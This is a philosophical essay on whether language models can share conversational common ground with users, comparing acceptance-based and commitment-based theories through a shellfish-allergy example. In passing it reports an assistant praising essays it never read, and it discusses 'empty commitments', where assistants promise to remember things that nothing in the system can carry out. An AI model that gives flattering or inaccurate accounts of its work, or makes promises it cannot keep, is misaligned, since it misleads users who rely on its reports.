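# Whether language models can be genuine parties to conversational common ground

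## What common ground is and what it would take to be a party to it

Common ground is the information that the parties to a conversation mutually treat as settled. People rely on it constantly. Someone who says "She did it" assumes the hearer already knows who "she" is and what "it" was. The philosopher Paul Grice brought the term into the study of language use in his lectures of 1967, and most of the theory since then has been about people. Many conversations now have a language model on one side, a program that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is an open question whether such a program can be a party to common ground, meaning a participant whose own attitudes or commitments help make something common ground, or whether it only produces text that makes it look like one.

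Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time", and the assistant answers, "I'll remember." The request comes from a test set that Tang, Shen and colleagues built to study promises made by chatbots (*Empty Commitments*, 2026). If two friends had this exchange, it would establish at least three things between them: that the speaker has the allergy, that the speaker wants the other to remember it, and that the other has committed to doing so. Bart Geurts makes a similar observation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) about a man who tells a woman, "I'll feed the cat." It becomes common ground between them that he said this and, more importantly, that he has expressed an intention and taken on a commitment.

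Suppose a user mentions a shellfish allergy and the assistant says it will remember. If the user's next message asks about paella and the assistant warns against the prawns, the information about the allergy is working much as common ground would. If the user opens a new conversation a week later and the assistant suggests paella, the allergy may never have been common ground, it may have been common ground and lapsed, or it may still be common ground and the assistant has broken its word. Choosing among these explanations requires a theory of what common ground is.

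### Information two people have, and information between them

Geurts compares two cases. In one, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. In the other, she sends a single email to both men. Fred and Barney know that Betty is coming in both cases, but only the joint email makes it common ground between them. After the joint email, Fred can say to Barney, "Shall we take her to lunch?", and expect him to understand. After the separate emails, the same remark may leave Barney wondering whom Fred means, because neither man knows that the other has heard.

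The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has a parallel case, in which Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the meeting to be common ground, each must expect it, and must also take it that they both expect it and that they both see matters this way. The entry concludes that common ground is a property of sets of individuals, not of individuals. In the allergy example, then, showing that the assistant "has" the information because the words are in the text it works from does little to show that the information is common ground. Fred also had the information about Betty after the separate emails, and that did not make it common ground.

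Assistants can easily end up in the position of the two men with their separate emails. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may draw on past chats, on details the user asked it to save, and on connected apps such as Gmail. Imagine that an old email to a restaurant mentions the shellfish allergy, and that ChatGPT silently leaves prawns off a menu it is planning. The user knows about the allergy and the system has the information, but the user does not know that the system has it. (ChatGPT sometimes lists its sources beneath a reply. A user who looked there would be a step closer to the joint email.)

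Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, draw the same line for personal agents (assistants that act on a user's behalf), separating information about the user from what the user and the agent have established together. In their example, an assistant proposes to turn down cold sales pitches from now on without asking. In one version the user agrees; in the other the user moves on to something else. A memory system may file the same instruction in both cases, and the note then doesn't show whether the user agreed, which determines whether the assistant may act on it. Knowing that the user dislikes sales pitches doesn't fill the gap, because the user can dislike them without having permitted the assistant to turn them down. By this measure the allergy example is a favourable case for the assistant, because the user stated the fact outright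 and asked the assistant to do something with it, and the assistant agreed.

### Three families of theory

The simplest family of accounts treats common ground as information, represented either as a set of propositions or as a set of possible worlds, which are the ways things might be given what the parties have settled. Suppose Betty and Barney agree that it will stay dry today but have not agreed whether it will be warm enough to swim. Their common ground is then a set of dry worlds, some warm and some cold. On this view, an assertion is an act that narrows the set, so when Betty reads the forecast and tells Barney that it will be warm enough, she removes the cold worlds.

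The container is useful as a record of what people have settled, but it doesn't show who settled it. Geurts points out that the set of worlds representing Betty and Barney's common ground may be exactly the set representing what they would merely happen to share if each had checked the weather alone. Nothing in the set's content or structure marks it as anybody's common ground. He also finds a second weakness, which bears on "I'll remember". If Barney promises to mow the lawn, the container view can delete the worlds in which he fails to mow it, but it would do the same for a plain assertion that the lawn will get mown. Theorists have added further structures for other kinds of speech act, such as a to-do list for commands, and Geurts regards these as patches that don't derive from the original idea. An assistant's memory file is almost literally a container. A line in it reading "allergic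 to shellfish" records the content but not whether anyone agreed to anything, or with whom.

On mentalist theories, common ground is a structure of mental states. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish defined it in 1979 as mutual belief with three levels: both parties believe the proposition, both believe that they both believe it, and both believe that in turn. Other versions replace belief with a different state. Knowledge seems too strong, since a false proposition, such as that Napoleon was Greek, can be common ground. Robert Stalnaker uses acceptance, which is treating something as true for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not one believes it. On these accounts, words change common ground only indirectly. If Wilma tells Betty that Fred snores, this becomes common ground because Betty takes Wilma to be sincere and trusts her to be right, and both of them recognize this. To be a party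 is to have the required states, including states about the other party's states. For the assistant to qualify, something in it would have to count as believing or accepting that the user has the allergy, and as taking the user to believe or accept it too.

Normative theories define common ground by what people are entitled to think or what they owe one another. David Lewis's version rests on shared reasons to believe. The version that matters most for assistants rests on commitments, which one party makes to another and can be held to. In Geurts's example, a passenger who gets into a taxi becomes obliged to name a destination and pay, and the driver becomes obliged to go there. We can know this without knowing what the driver is thinking. To be a party to common ground on this kind of theory, one must be able to owe things and be owed them. Geurts adds that a commitment holds only if the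 other side accepts it. If the assistant is a party in this sense, then when it says "I'll remember", the user is entitled to hold it to that.

These last two families can give different verdicts on the same conversation. A driver stopped for speeding tells the officer he is in a hurry and wonders aloud whether there is some way to settle the matter right now. Both may believe that he is offering a bribe, yet he has not committed himself to anything. A liar, conversely, is committed to a claim he does not believe. Geurts treats such cases as exceptions. He holds that mutual belief and mutual commitment normally occur together among people, which is partly why he regards the two kinds of theory as complementary. But this is a generalisation about people. A system might keep excellent track of what a user has told it and have no obligations to the user. Or a company might have an obligation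 to the user because of a sentence its product generated, even if nobody believed the sentence.

For all their differences, the accounts Geurts considers viable agree that common ground is mutual *something*. They disagree about what goes in the blank.

### What the user is talking to

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a language model as a network of simple computing units whose connections have numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of replies enables the network to hold a conversation. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Telling it about shellfish doesn't change them, though a company may use the chat to train a later version.

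The model takes in the conversation itself only through its context window, the text it can take into account when it produces a reply. *Context windows*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares this to working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The software sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn, so when an assistant mentions the allergy four messages later, the user's original sentence is still part of the text it is processing.

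The deployer, the company or person who puts the model into service, also adds instructions and descriptions of tools to this text, usually out of the user's sight. As a long conversation nears the limit, a chat application may remove the oldest messages from the text or have the model replace them with a summary. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, warns that the summary may lose details. The model could therefore lose access to the mention of the allergy partway through a conversation, while the user can still scroll up and see it.

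Persistent memory, meaning notes stored outside the model, carries information from one conversation to the next. In the tutorial's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the software adds the note to the context before the user's first message. Anthropic describes the reader of the note as "a later instance of Claude". ChatGPT keeps both saved memories and a looser set of details from past chats. A user can switch memory off, and a temporary chat creates no memories. The same model may therefore tell two users "I'll remember" when memory is available for only one of them. Tang and colleagues call the promise to the other user an *empty commitment*, which is a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or runtime setup can carry out. Even when the model has a memory tool, it still has to write the note.

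An ordinary chatbot does not run again until the user writes, so it cannot review what it said about the allergy or add something on Friday that it had left out. Some products can also run the model at other times. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start at a set time, check for changes, or respond to an event such as an incoming email. Free accounts can have up to three active tasks and cannot create event-driven ones. In their experiments, Tang and colleagues treat scheduling, memory and the ability to hand work to human staff as separate additions, any of which a deployer may leave out. The allergy promise requires less than "I'll remind you tomorrow" because the information only has to be available when the user returns.

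"The assistant" may refer to the weights, which serve many users at once, to one running conversation, to a conversation together with its notes, or to the product and the company behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory, not with an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Anyone who claims that the assistant is a party to common ground has to say which of these they mean.

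### Two questions to keep apart from this one

One question is whether the model's words mean anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that they do, and that this is "a low bar". When Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, whether or not Claude has a mind or means anything by it. They illustrate the point with a chat in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT how it would judge her essays. It replied that it would read them as an editor would, and then praised pieces it had never retrieved. The reply misled her because its words had their usual meaning. Likewise, "I'll remember" can be an empty or broken assurance only because it means something. Some philosophers reject this approach because they think a system trained on text alone never connects words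 with things. But even if Stone and Stojnić are right, that doesn't settle whether a model can be a party to common ground. A recorded voice in a lift that announces the third floor is meaningful, but hardly anyone would say that it shares common ground with the passengers.

Successful communication doesn't settle whether an assistant is a party to common ground either. Geurts considers an anonymous pamphlet that someone picks up two years after it was written. The reader understands the claim and may come to believe it, but the author knew nothing of this reader, and it is doubtful that the two have any mutual beliefs. Geurts concludes that people can sometimes communicate without common ground. Unlike a pamphlet, an assistant answers, and people ordinarily establish common ground through quick exchanges of "yes", "which one?" and "no, the other". The pamphlet example therefore leaves open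 whether assistants are parties to common ground, but it does show that understanding an assistant and getting a sensible reply from it is only weak evidence that they are.

The other question is whether a model is conscious. None of the definitions above mentions consciousness, and Millière and Buckner treat meaning, attitudes, agency and consciousness as distinct debates. But mentalist theories require attitudes, so a philosopher who thinks that only conscious beings can have beliefs will take those theories to require consciousness too. Chalmers avoids this issue by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether there is a mind behind them. Whether quasi-beliefs are enough for common ground is a separate question.

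### Where the positions part

Some philosophers hold that acceptance is enough to make a model a party, while others hold that a party must be answerable for its commitments. On a third view, the user only pretends that the ground is shared, and on a fourth, the real party is the company behind the model. Much of the disagreement is about steadiness, mutuality, persistence and accountability.

Steadiness is a problem even within a single conversation. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, maintains that language models have no stable representation of a common ground and that engineers would have to build one separately, using conventional software. If slightly rewording the paella question makes the warning about prawns disappear, it is hard to say that the assistant was ever treating the allergy as true. This problem matters most for the acceptance view, because that view requires little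 of a party beyond treating things as true.

Every theory of common ground requires mutuality, but *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that mutual knowledge and mutual belief may not be sensible goals between people and language models. One response is to look for a weaker kind of sharing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers a different account, in which people pretend that an artificial agent is a real agent of an unusual type, and any common ground they build with it exists only within that pretence.

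The same entry ties the common ground of friends and colleagues to memory of what they have been through together, so preserving it takes more than storing information. If a model begins Thursday's conversation with a note from Tuesday's, the old common ground may continue, or the model may be a newcomer that has been briefed but has not yet established any common ground with the user.

The remaining issue is accountability in the case of the user who gets the paella recipe a week later. Someone who thinks acceptance is enough can say that the common ground no longer exists and that nobody has to answer for its loss. A commitment theorist has to say who is bound by the commitment, and it is not obvious how a user could hold a set of weights to one. The company can at least receive a complaint, but it took no part in the conversation, and quite possibly nobody who works there has heard of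 the allergy.

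## The view that acceptance is enough

The acceptance view sets the lowest bar for counting a language model as a party to common ground. A party has to treat certain things as true while the conversation lasts and take the other side to be doing the same. It need not believe those things, be sincere, or be answerable to anyone. The view grows out of Robert Stalnaker's work on what speakers take for granted. Stalnaker was writing about people, so extending the view to language models requires some argument.

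### Stalnaker's definition

In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) first treats common ground as common belief, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without limit. He then complicates this picture, because people often rely on things that one or both of them don't believe. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man has Perrier in his cocktail glass, but he doesn't correct her because the drink is beside the point. Alice may be humouring Bob in the same way, knowing about the Perrier but supposing that he doesn't. They may even both know, and each know that the other knows, but keep calling the drink a martini because the description picks out the right man.

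Bob accepts the proposition about the martini. For Stalnaker, accepting a proposition means ignoring, at least for now, the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason to do so is believing it, which makes belief one kind of acceptance. But a court presumes innocence to be fair, a planner assumes bad weather to be ready for it, and someone in an argument may grant a point to see where it leads.

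A proposition φ is then common ground in a group if:

1. everyone accepts φ for the purposes of the conversation;
2. everyone believes that everyone accepts φ;
3. everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts φ; and so on.

The first line requires only that people accept φ, but the second requires them to *believe* that the others accept it. Stalnaker rules out using acceptance at every level because Bob can play along only if he can tell what Alice is taking for granted, and pretending to know wouldn't help him find the man. Similarly, a liar who wants the lie to be understood has to believe that the hearer has the information needed to interpret it.

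People rarely announce what they accept. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and Bob didn't know she had a sister. Once she has spoken, it is common belief between them that Alice takes it to be common belief that she has a sister. Bob has no reason to doubt her, so he also believes she has a sister. In Stalnaker's logic, those two premises entail that it is now common belief that Alice has a sister. Philosophers call this process *accommodation*. It works even if Bob rejects what Alice said, for instance by replying that her sister can take a bus. A user can introduce a shellfish allergy in the same way, by asking for a paella that is "safe with my allergy" without having mentioned one.

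### What Bratman and Cohen add

Two philosophers had already written about acceptance in 1992, with decisions in mind more than conversations. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical reasoning draws on more than beliefs. For example, someone budgeting for a new roof may use the highest of three quotes although she expects to pay less and would tell a friend so. Running out of money halfway would be costly, so it is reasonable for her to accept the high figure when she budgets but not when she chats. Bratman distinguishes this from mere supposition and from pretence, as the example illustrates, because she uses the figure to decide what to do with her savings. He also connects acceptance with planning. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their later selves. Bratman explains at the start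 of the essay that plans help by ruling out options that don't fit.

He adds that acceptance need not include everything one believes. This helps with a contradiction that Geurts, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, finds in Stalnaker's later position. Stalnaker suggested in 2014 that two people might mutually believe something that is not common ground, because one of them won't acknowledge it. The driver who hints at a bribe would be an example. But if believing is a way of accepting, whatever two people mutually believe they also mutually accept, which makes it common ground. One way out is to say that accepting something *for the purposes of a conversation* involves being ready to use it there, which the driver is not. For a model, this would mean that a line about shellfish in the context window doesn't amount to acceptance until it affects the conversation.

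L. J. Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), separates the two attitudes more sharply. He treats belief as an involuntary disposition that comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, and acceptance as a voluntary, active, all-or-nothing policy of using a proposition as a premise. A defence lawyer may be unable to stop suspecting her client, but she can decide to argue from his innocence. Cohen also holds that acceptance is "subjectively closed under deducibility", meaning that a person must also accept whatever she sees follows from what she accepts. If the lawyer accepts that her client was at home at ten, and sees that nobody at home at ten could have robbed the shop, she has to accept that he didn't rob it. Belief isn't closed in this way, so she may still suspect him.

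Stalnaker treats belief as one way of accepting something, while Bratman and Cohen distinguish belief from acceptance. All three connect acceptance with what people go on to say or do, so it should have observable effects on behaviour.

### Looking for acceptance in the allergy example

Someone who accepts a proposition uses it as a premise, takes it for granted in what they say, gives it up when the person who supplied it retracts it, and relies on it only for the purpose for which they accepted it. Suppose the user's sentence about the shellfish allergy is in the model's context window.

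To use the allergy as a premise, the assistant must do more than leave the prawns out of the paella, because many recipes also call for a stock made with prawn heads. If it mentions the prawn heads but includes the stock anyway, it has repeated the fact of the allergy without reasoning from it, and by Cohen's closure condition it hasn't accepted it. An assistant that changes the stock, takes oyster sauce off the shopping list and suggests somewhere other than the seafood bar for Friday's dinner is clearly using the information as a premise. The more varied the requests, the harder it is to explain its success as an association between the words "shellfish" and "prawns".

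A reply such as "chicken and rabbit would suit you better" takes the allergy for granted without restating it. Stalnaker also requires that the speaker take the others to be presupposing the same thing. If the assistant learned of the allergy from the old restaurant email, which the user doesn't know it has seen, "Since you can't have prawns" would baffle her. A party that kept track of common ground would first explain where it had found the information. A model that used the same words whether or not the user knew it had seen the email would reason well from the allergy but presuppose it inappropriately.

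Now the user writes that her test came back negative and she isn't allergic after all, so the prawns should return. The original sentence is still in the context window, next to the correction, but that isn't a defect in itself. Stalnaker treats an utterance as a *manifest event*, like the lights going out in a room where two people are sitting, because both immediately recognise that it has happened. Rejecting what someone said doesn't undo the fact that they said it, and a friend would also remember having heard about the allergy. The test is whether the old sentence still affects the recipes. Dropping the allergy here also differs from caving under pressure, which many experiments have studied, because the user has authority over her own medical history and has given a reason.

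The last mark is easiest to see with an explicit supposition. A user planning a party for twelve says, "Assume everyone coming on Saturday has a shellfish allergy." The menu should contain no shellfish. If she then asks how many of her guests are actually likely to be allergic, the assistant should answer something like "probably none, perhaps one". If it answered "twelve", it would be applying an assumption meant only for the menu to a question about the real guests. Language models routinely write proofs by contradiction, which assume a claim, derive something impossible from it and then discard it. They can therefore confine an assumption, at least when words mark where it starts and stops.

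Often nothing in a conversation shows that an assistant is only accepting what a user has said. Suppose the user with the allergy asks what she could use instead of the prawns in a traditional Valencian paella. The traditional recipe has chicken and rabbit, and no prawns. The assistant may correct her or just suggest chicken. If it suggests chicken and later gives the right recipe when she asks what Valencians really put in, it has done roughly what Bob did with the martini. If it instead answers that prawns are traditional, her mistake has changed what it would otherwise have said, which is closer to being misled than to accepting something for a purpose.

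### The case for admitting models

Treating a proposition as true doesn't require being made of any particular material, or having any experience of doing it. A model that shows these marks throughout a conversation therefore has a good claim to meet the first line of Stalnaker's definition. The later lines call for belief, and for these, defenders of the view can borrow from Chalmers. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if an appropriate way of interpreting its behaviour would ascribe the belief that p to it. Interpretivists hold that meeting this condition is what it is to believe that p. Most philosophers reject that theory, but Chalmers avoids the dispute by using the condition only to define a new term. If an assistant quasi-believes that a recipe is the most helpful reply, and has a quasi-desire to be helpful, it will tend to give that recipe. This explanation leaves open whether the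 assistant has experiences or genuine beliefs.

The definition of common ground can be amended to require quasi-belief wherever it now requires the model to believe something. The user and the assistant both accept that she is allergic, she believes that the assistant accepts it, the assistant quasi-believes that she does, and so on. Stalnaker used common ground to explain why speakers can leave so much out and still be understood. The amended definition gives the same explanation when the user types "and what about Friday?" and gets a restaurant where she can eat. Anyone who still denies that the assistant is a party to common ground should be able to name something that common ground does between people and that this substitute fails to do. Commitment theorists think they can, but the objection that the model doesn't *really* believe anything does not by itself identify such a difference.

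Requiring this particular combination of quasi-attitudes excludes some simple systems, even though Chalmers himself says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. His example is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose map lets us interpret it as believing that a flat has a certain layout. The Roomba fails at the second line because it does nothing that calls for ascribing to it a view of what its owner accepts. Benjamin Congdon, reviewing Chalmers's paper on his website, raises the case of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, which one could describe as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. ELIZA fails before the second line, since it mostly turned people's statements back on them and could not have worked out what an allergy meant for dinner.

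Congdon also objects that a single prompt can overturn a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain will talk as a villain would. To him, this looks less like a psychological state than a prediction that depends heavily on context. That may be a serious problem for anyone who wants to credit models with beliefs, but it is a smaller one for acceptance, which on Bratman's account varies with context anyway. A barrister, for example, changes her premises when she changes sides between cases. A shift in a model's premises would be worrying if nobody had changed the purpose of the conversation.

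*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, raises a different worry. Developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, so imitation could explain whatever the models do. An animal that shows signs of pain did not learn them by copying creatures in pain. The paper is about genuine belief and experience, and the notion of quasi-belief is designed to leave open whether models have either. The worry has less force against acceptance, because an assistant that rewrites the whole shopping list is treating the allergy as true, however it came to do so.

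The point about imitation does, however, count against acknowledgements as evidence of acceptance. Speakers usually have to infer that the other side has accepted something. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (1996) presents a computational model in which what speakers assume to be mutual is open to revision as the other person supplies evidence. Between people, a "right" or an "OK" is decent evidence, but a language model trained on human conversation would produce "Got it" at the right moment whether or not the information affected what came next. The stock and the shopping list are much better evidence than the acknowledgement.

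### Whether acceptance rests on belief

Stalnaker wrote in 2014 that belief is the default setting for acceptance in conversation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes to mean that accepting something without believing it is a special thing to do. This suggests the objection that acceptance without belief makes sense only as an occasional departure by someone who normally believes what they accept. Bob can go along with talk of a martini because he sets aside his own view of what is in the glass. On this reasoning, a system without beliefs has no view to set aside, so its behaviour only resembles Bob's.

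But common ground doesn't require belief, even though belief is the default. The definition uses acceptance so that people can share ground they don't believe in, as when a seminar spends an afternoon working within a theory that everyone in the room thinks is false. The model may also have something to set aside. If it works with the user's idea of Valencian paella but gives a different recipe when she asks directly, what it uses in the conversation differs from what it would otherwise say. That difference plays the same role as Bob's private knowledge of the Perrier. It may not be a difference between acceptance and genuine belief, but the objection needs to explain why genuine belief is necessary.

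The objection does bear on what users will expect. A friend who believes that the user is allergic will act on it next month and mention it to whoever is cooking, because a belief isn't tied to the conversation in which she acquired it. But acceptance for the purposes of a conversation may end when the conversation does. A user who hears "noted" and takes it as she would from a friend will expect the information to carry over, but the acceptance view doesn't justify that expectation.

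### Whether a model can adopt a policy

Cohen's account is a bigger problem for this view. If acceptance is a policy that someone adopts, it requires an agent. When a model processes the sentence about shellfish, its weights determine how the sentence affects the reply, and it is hard to find a point at which anything decides to take the allergy as given. By Cohen's criteria, this looks more like belief than acceptance because it is involuntary and passive, and it arguably comes in degrees, since the model works by assigning probabilities to the next token. This undermines the view's appeal, which was that models might be able to accept things even if they couldn't believe them.

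A defender can use Stalnaker's category of acceptance instead. It includes ordinary beliefs, which nobody chooses, so it can't require a choice. This works, but it gives up Cohen's idea of a policy, which explained why acceptance should extend from the prawns to the prawn stock. Without that idea, a defender has to look for such consistency in the model's behaviour case by case.

One can also judge voluntariness by behavior. A person can accept a premise on request and can refuse to when there is good reason. An assistant will plan a menu on the assumption that all twelve guests are allergic, but it may well refuse to assume that prawns are safe for someone who has just described a severe reaction. Chalmers calls the systems that people talk to quasi-agents, and a quasi-desire to keep the user from harm would explain why the assistant accepts the first premise and refuses the second.

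It is much less clear whether there is real agency behind this. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet philosophers' main conditions for having mental representations. They are more cautious about whether models have stable dispositions to act, and judge the data inconclusive. So the answer depends on what a policy requires. A model can have a policy if that means only a pattern of using a premise that responds to requests and reasons. But if a policy needs an agent's decision behind it, Cohen's kind of acceptance remains unproven for models, and his objection stands against anyone who relies specifically on his account.

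### Belief from the second level up

The name "acceptance is enough" is slightly misleading for a view based on Stalnaker's definition, because only the first condition of that definition is about acceptance. The rest require the parties to have beliefs about each other. In Stalnaker's formal treatment of common belief, a group has a common belief exactly when every member believes that it does, so one member without beliefs is enough to prevent it. If the higher levels of common ground work similarly, then a model that accepts the claim about the allergy but has no beliefs has no common ground with anyone.

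One response is to use acceptance at every level of the definition. *We talk to people, not contexts* (Harris 2019) states Stalnaker's more recent view this way: each person accepts p, accepts that the others accept it, accepts that everyone accepts that everyone accepts it, and so on. This removes belief from the definition, but it is open to the argument from 2002. If the user and the assistant merely treated each other as having accepted the allergy, regardless of whether they had, then "and what about Friday?" would get a sensible answer only by luck.

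A better response starts from Stalnaker's reason for requiring belief at the higher levels, which was to make the information people need for interpreting one another available to them. A quasi-belief that reliably reflects what the user is taking for granted makes that information available to the model and lets it interpret her. So his reason doesn't obviously exclude a functional stand-in. Much then depends on whether models do keep track of what a user has and hasn't accepted, which is a matter for experiment. The objection succeeds against a version of the view that does without any attitudes towards the other party, but it succeeds against the version with quasi-belief only if experiments show that models don't reliably keep track of what the user has accepted.

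Under this definition, common ground also depends on what the user believes. If she thinks of the assistant as a glorified autocomplete, she doesn't believe that it accepts anything, so nothing is common ground between them even if the model meets every condition that applies to it. She can still talk to it as though they had common ground. Stalnaker imagines being in a country whose language he doesn't speak and asking a stranger, in English, whether there is a public toilet nearby. He presumes a common language while only hoping for one, and with luck it soon becomes common belief that they both speak English. A sceptical user who asks for something "safe with my allergy" is in a similar position, and a run of good answers might change what she believes about the assistant.

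### Harris's objection to the role of common ground

Harris thinks theorists use common ground to explain too much. In his view, the essential aim of an assertion, a question or a request is to change the hearer's mind, and making something common ground is optional. He is arguing against theories on which the essential aim is to change what the participants publicly share.

His main example adapts a well-known puzzle. Two generals on opposite hills want to attack an enemy in the valley between them, and either will lose badly if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy will probably capture. If General A sends "we will attack at dawn" and General B receives it, A still doesn't know that B has received it, so A won't attack, and B can work this out. Confirmations don't help, because each one may get lost too. The generals can never make the plan common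 ground. They give up on it, and A adds that some of his men keep getting cholera. B replies that A should tell them to stop eating and drinking near the latrines. The message arrives, A gives the order, and the epidemic subsides. B has obviously communicated with A, although he had no hope of making his advice common ground and didn't need to. B's word "them" even refers successfully to men mentioned in a message that never became common ground.

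Harris argues that everyday life is full of such cases. A traveller tells a waiter that he is vegetarian, but doubts that the waiter has understood until a dish without meat arrives. People email friends who rarely open their inboxes. Someone may write a letter for a daughter to read only after the writer's death. Harris distinguishes several ways an assertion can succeed. For example, the hearer may recognise what the speaker wants her to accept, she may accept it, or she and the speaker may *commonly* accept it. Common acceptance requires that the hearer accept the claim, but she can accept it without common acceptance.

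This weakens the behavioural case for admitting models. Like the dish without meat, a paella without prawns is good evidence that the model has understood the message and is using it, but that satisfies only the first line of the definition. An exchange about the allergy could go smoothly without any common ground. Harris still needs the first line, though, because he thinks asserting something aims at the addressee's acceptance. On his view, a user can succeed in telling an assistant about her allergy only if the assistant can accept what she says.

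Harris also mentions a rival theory on which models would easily count as parties to common ground. Matthew Stone, Una Stojnić and others have developed this theory, which holds that grammar and the record of what people have said so far fix the context of a conversation, whatever the participants think. A chat transcript is such a record. Harris replies that people can be mistaken about the history of their own conversation, and that what they accept will then determine how it continues. Long chats provide an example he didn't have in mind. If a summary leaves out the allergy, the next recipe may contain prawns even if the transcript on the user's screen still mentions it, so predicting the recipe requires knowing what information the model is working with.

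Harris allows that speakers sometimes aim at common ground. His generals do, because neither can safely act without being sure of the other. The user who asks an assistant to remember her allergy is in a milder version of their situation. She wants to be able to stop mentioning it, which requires both that the message got through and that she can count on the assistant to treat the allergy as settled when she leaves it out.

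## The view that common ground needs accountable commitment

Commitment theorists think common ground consists of relations in which people are accountable to each other. A user can count on an assistant the way she counts on a kettle, by expecting it to keep working, but nobody has let her down if the kettle breaks. If a friend says he'll remember that she doesn't eat prawns and then serves them to her, she has a complaint, and he owes her at least an apology. The acceptance view leaves out this accountability, so commitment theorists think it might credit a model with common ground merely for being reliable.

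### Commitment as a relation

Geurts, who sets out this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes a commitment as C(x, y, p), meaning that x has a commitment to y that p is true. Unlike a belief, a commitment is always to someone. The user can believe that she has an allergy without being committed to anyone. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* makes the same point about speech in general, and finds a gap in responsibility when a chatbot replaces one of the speakers.

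Promises fit the pattern too, except that the speaker commits to an action rather than a claim. They usually create more than one commitment. If Fred promises Wilma that he will mow the lawn, he is committed to mowing it and to not saying or implying that he won't. A speaker who says "I'll remember" about an allergy would be committed to having the information ready next time, and to not suggesting in the meantime that he intends to forget it.

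Two people share a commitment when each has it towards the other, so that C(x, y, p) and C(y, x, p) both hold. In one of Geurts's examples, Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. Normally both end up committed to the claim that there was a squirrel, and either can object if the other later talks as though there had been none. But if Barney doubts Fred's eyesight and asks whether he is sure, Barney accepts that Fred is committed to the claim without committing himself to it.

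Geurts links the two directions with the Acceptance principle:

If C(x, y, p), then C(y, x, C(x, y, p)).

Under this principle, x can't be committed to y unless y is committed to x's having that commitment. Despite its name, the principle is unrelated to acceptance in Stalnaker's sense.

The idea comes from Margaret Gilbert's work on promising, in which "the promisee must do something of an accepting rather than a rejecting" kind. If Fred says he'll mow the lawn and Wilma replies that he must be joking, he has made no commitment that she can hold him to. Replying "I hear you" isn't enough either, though a nod may be. In the allergy example, the user asked for the promise, so there is little doubt that she accepts it. But a user who answers "I'll remember" with "no you won't, you never do" has rejected the offer. On this account, she could not justifiably complain of a broken promise a week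 later, even if the assistant were a person.

Gilbert's wider theory concerns *joint commitment*. She holds that when two people agree to go for a walk together, they commit themselves as a unit, rather than each forming a private commitment that happens to match the other's. They do this by each openly showing readiness to commit, and afterwards neither can call it off alone. If one of them strides ahead and disappears, the other has the standing to object. Gilbert also requires that their readiness be common knowledge between them, so on her account some common ground must exist before any joint commitment does. Geurts holds that common ground itself consists of commitments.

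### From shared to mutual commitment

Suppose a user has told an assistant that she is allergic to shellfish, and the assistant has accepted this. Suppose also, for the moment, that assistants can have commitments.

1. C(u, a, p) and C(a, u, p). They share the commitment.
2. C(a, u, C(u, a, p)) and C(u, a, C(a, u, p)). This comes from applying the Acceptance principle to each half of line 1. The assistant is now committed to the user's being committed, and the user to the assistant's being committed.

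By a further rule, which Geurts calls Stacking, anyone who is committed to p is also committed to being so committed. Someone who has just told a friend that she has an allergy can hardly deny having taken a position on it. Stacking and line 2 together commit both parties to the whole of line 1. Line 1 has therefore become the content of a new shared commitment, to which the same rules apply, and this yields a third level, then a fourth, without end. Geurts concludes that two people are mutually committed to something exactly when they share a commitment to it. (He credits this result to the Acceptance principle alone, although his definition of the second level seems to need Stacking as well.)

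An endless series is a problem for theories based on belief, because nobody seems to have infinitely many beliefs about a squirrel. It isn't a problem for a theory based on commitment, since people can be committed to things they have never thought about. A user who says that she can't eat any shellfish is committed to not being able to eat langoustines, even if she has never heard of them.

It also follows from Geurts's account that even a one-sided commitment creates some common ground. If Barney doubts Fred's claim about the squirrel but accepts that Fred is committed to it, their common ground includes Fred's commitment but not the claim itself.

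### If a model cannot be committed

Suppose instead that the assistant can't be committed to anyone about anything. Then the user can't be committed to the assistant either. If the user were, C(u, a, p) would hold for some p, and by the Acceptance principle so would C(a, u, C(u, a, p)), which is a commitment by the assistant.

On this theory, nothing is common ground between the user and the assistant. Her own words don't count any more than the assistant's promise does. It isn't common ground that she has an allergy, or even that she has claimed to have one. If she invented the allergy, she has typed a falsehood, but she hasn't broken a commitment to the assistant.

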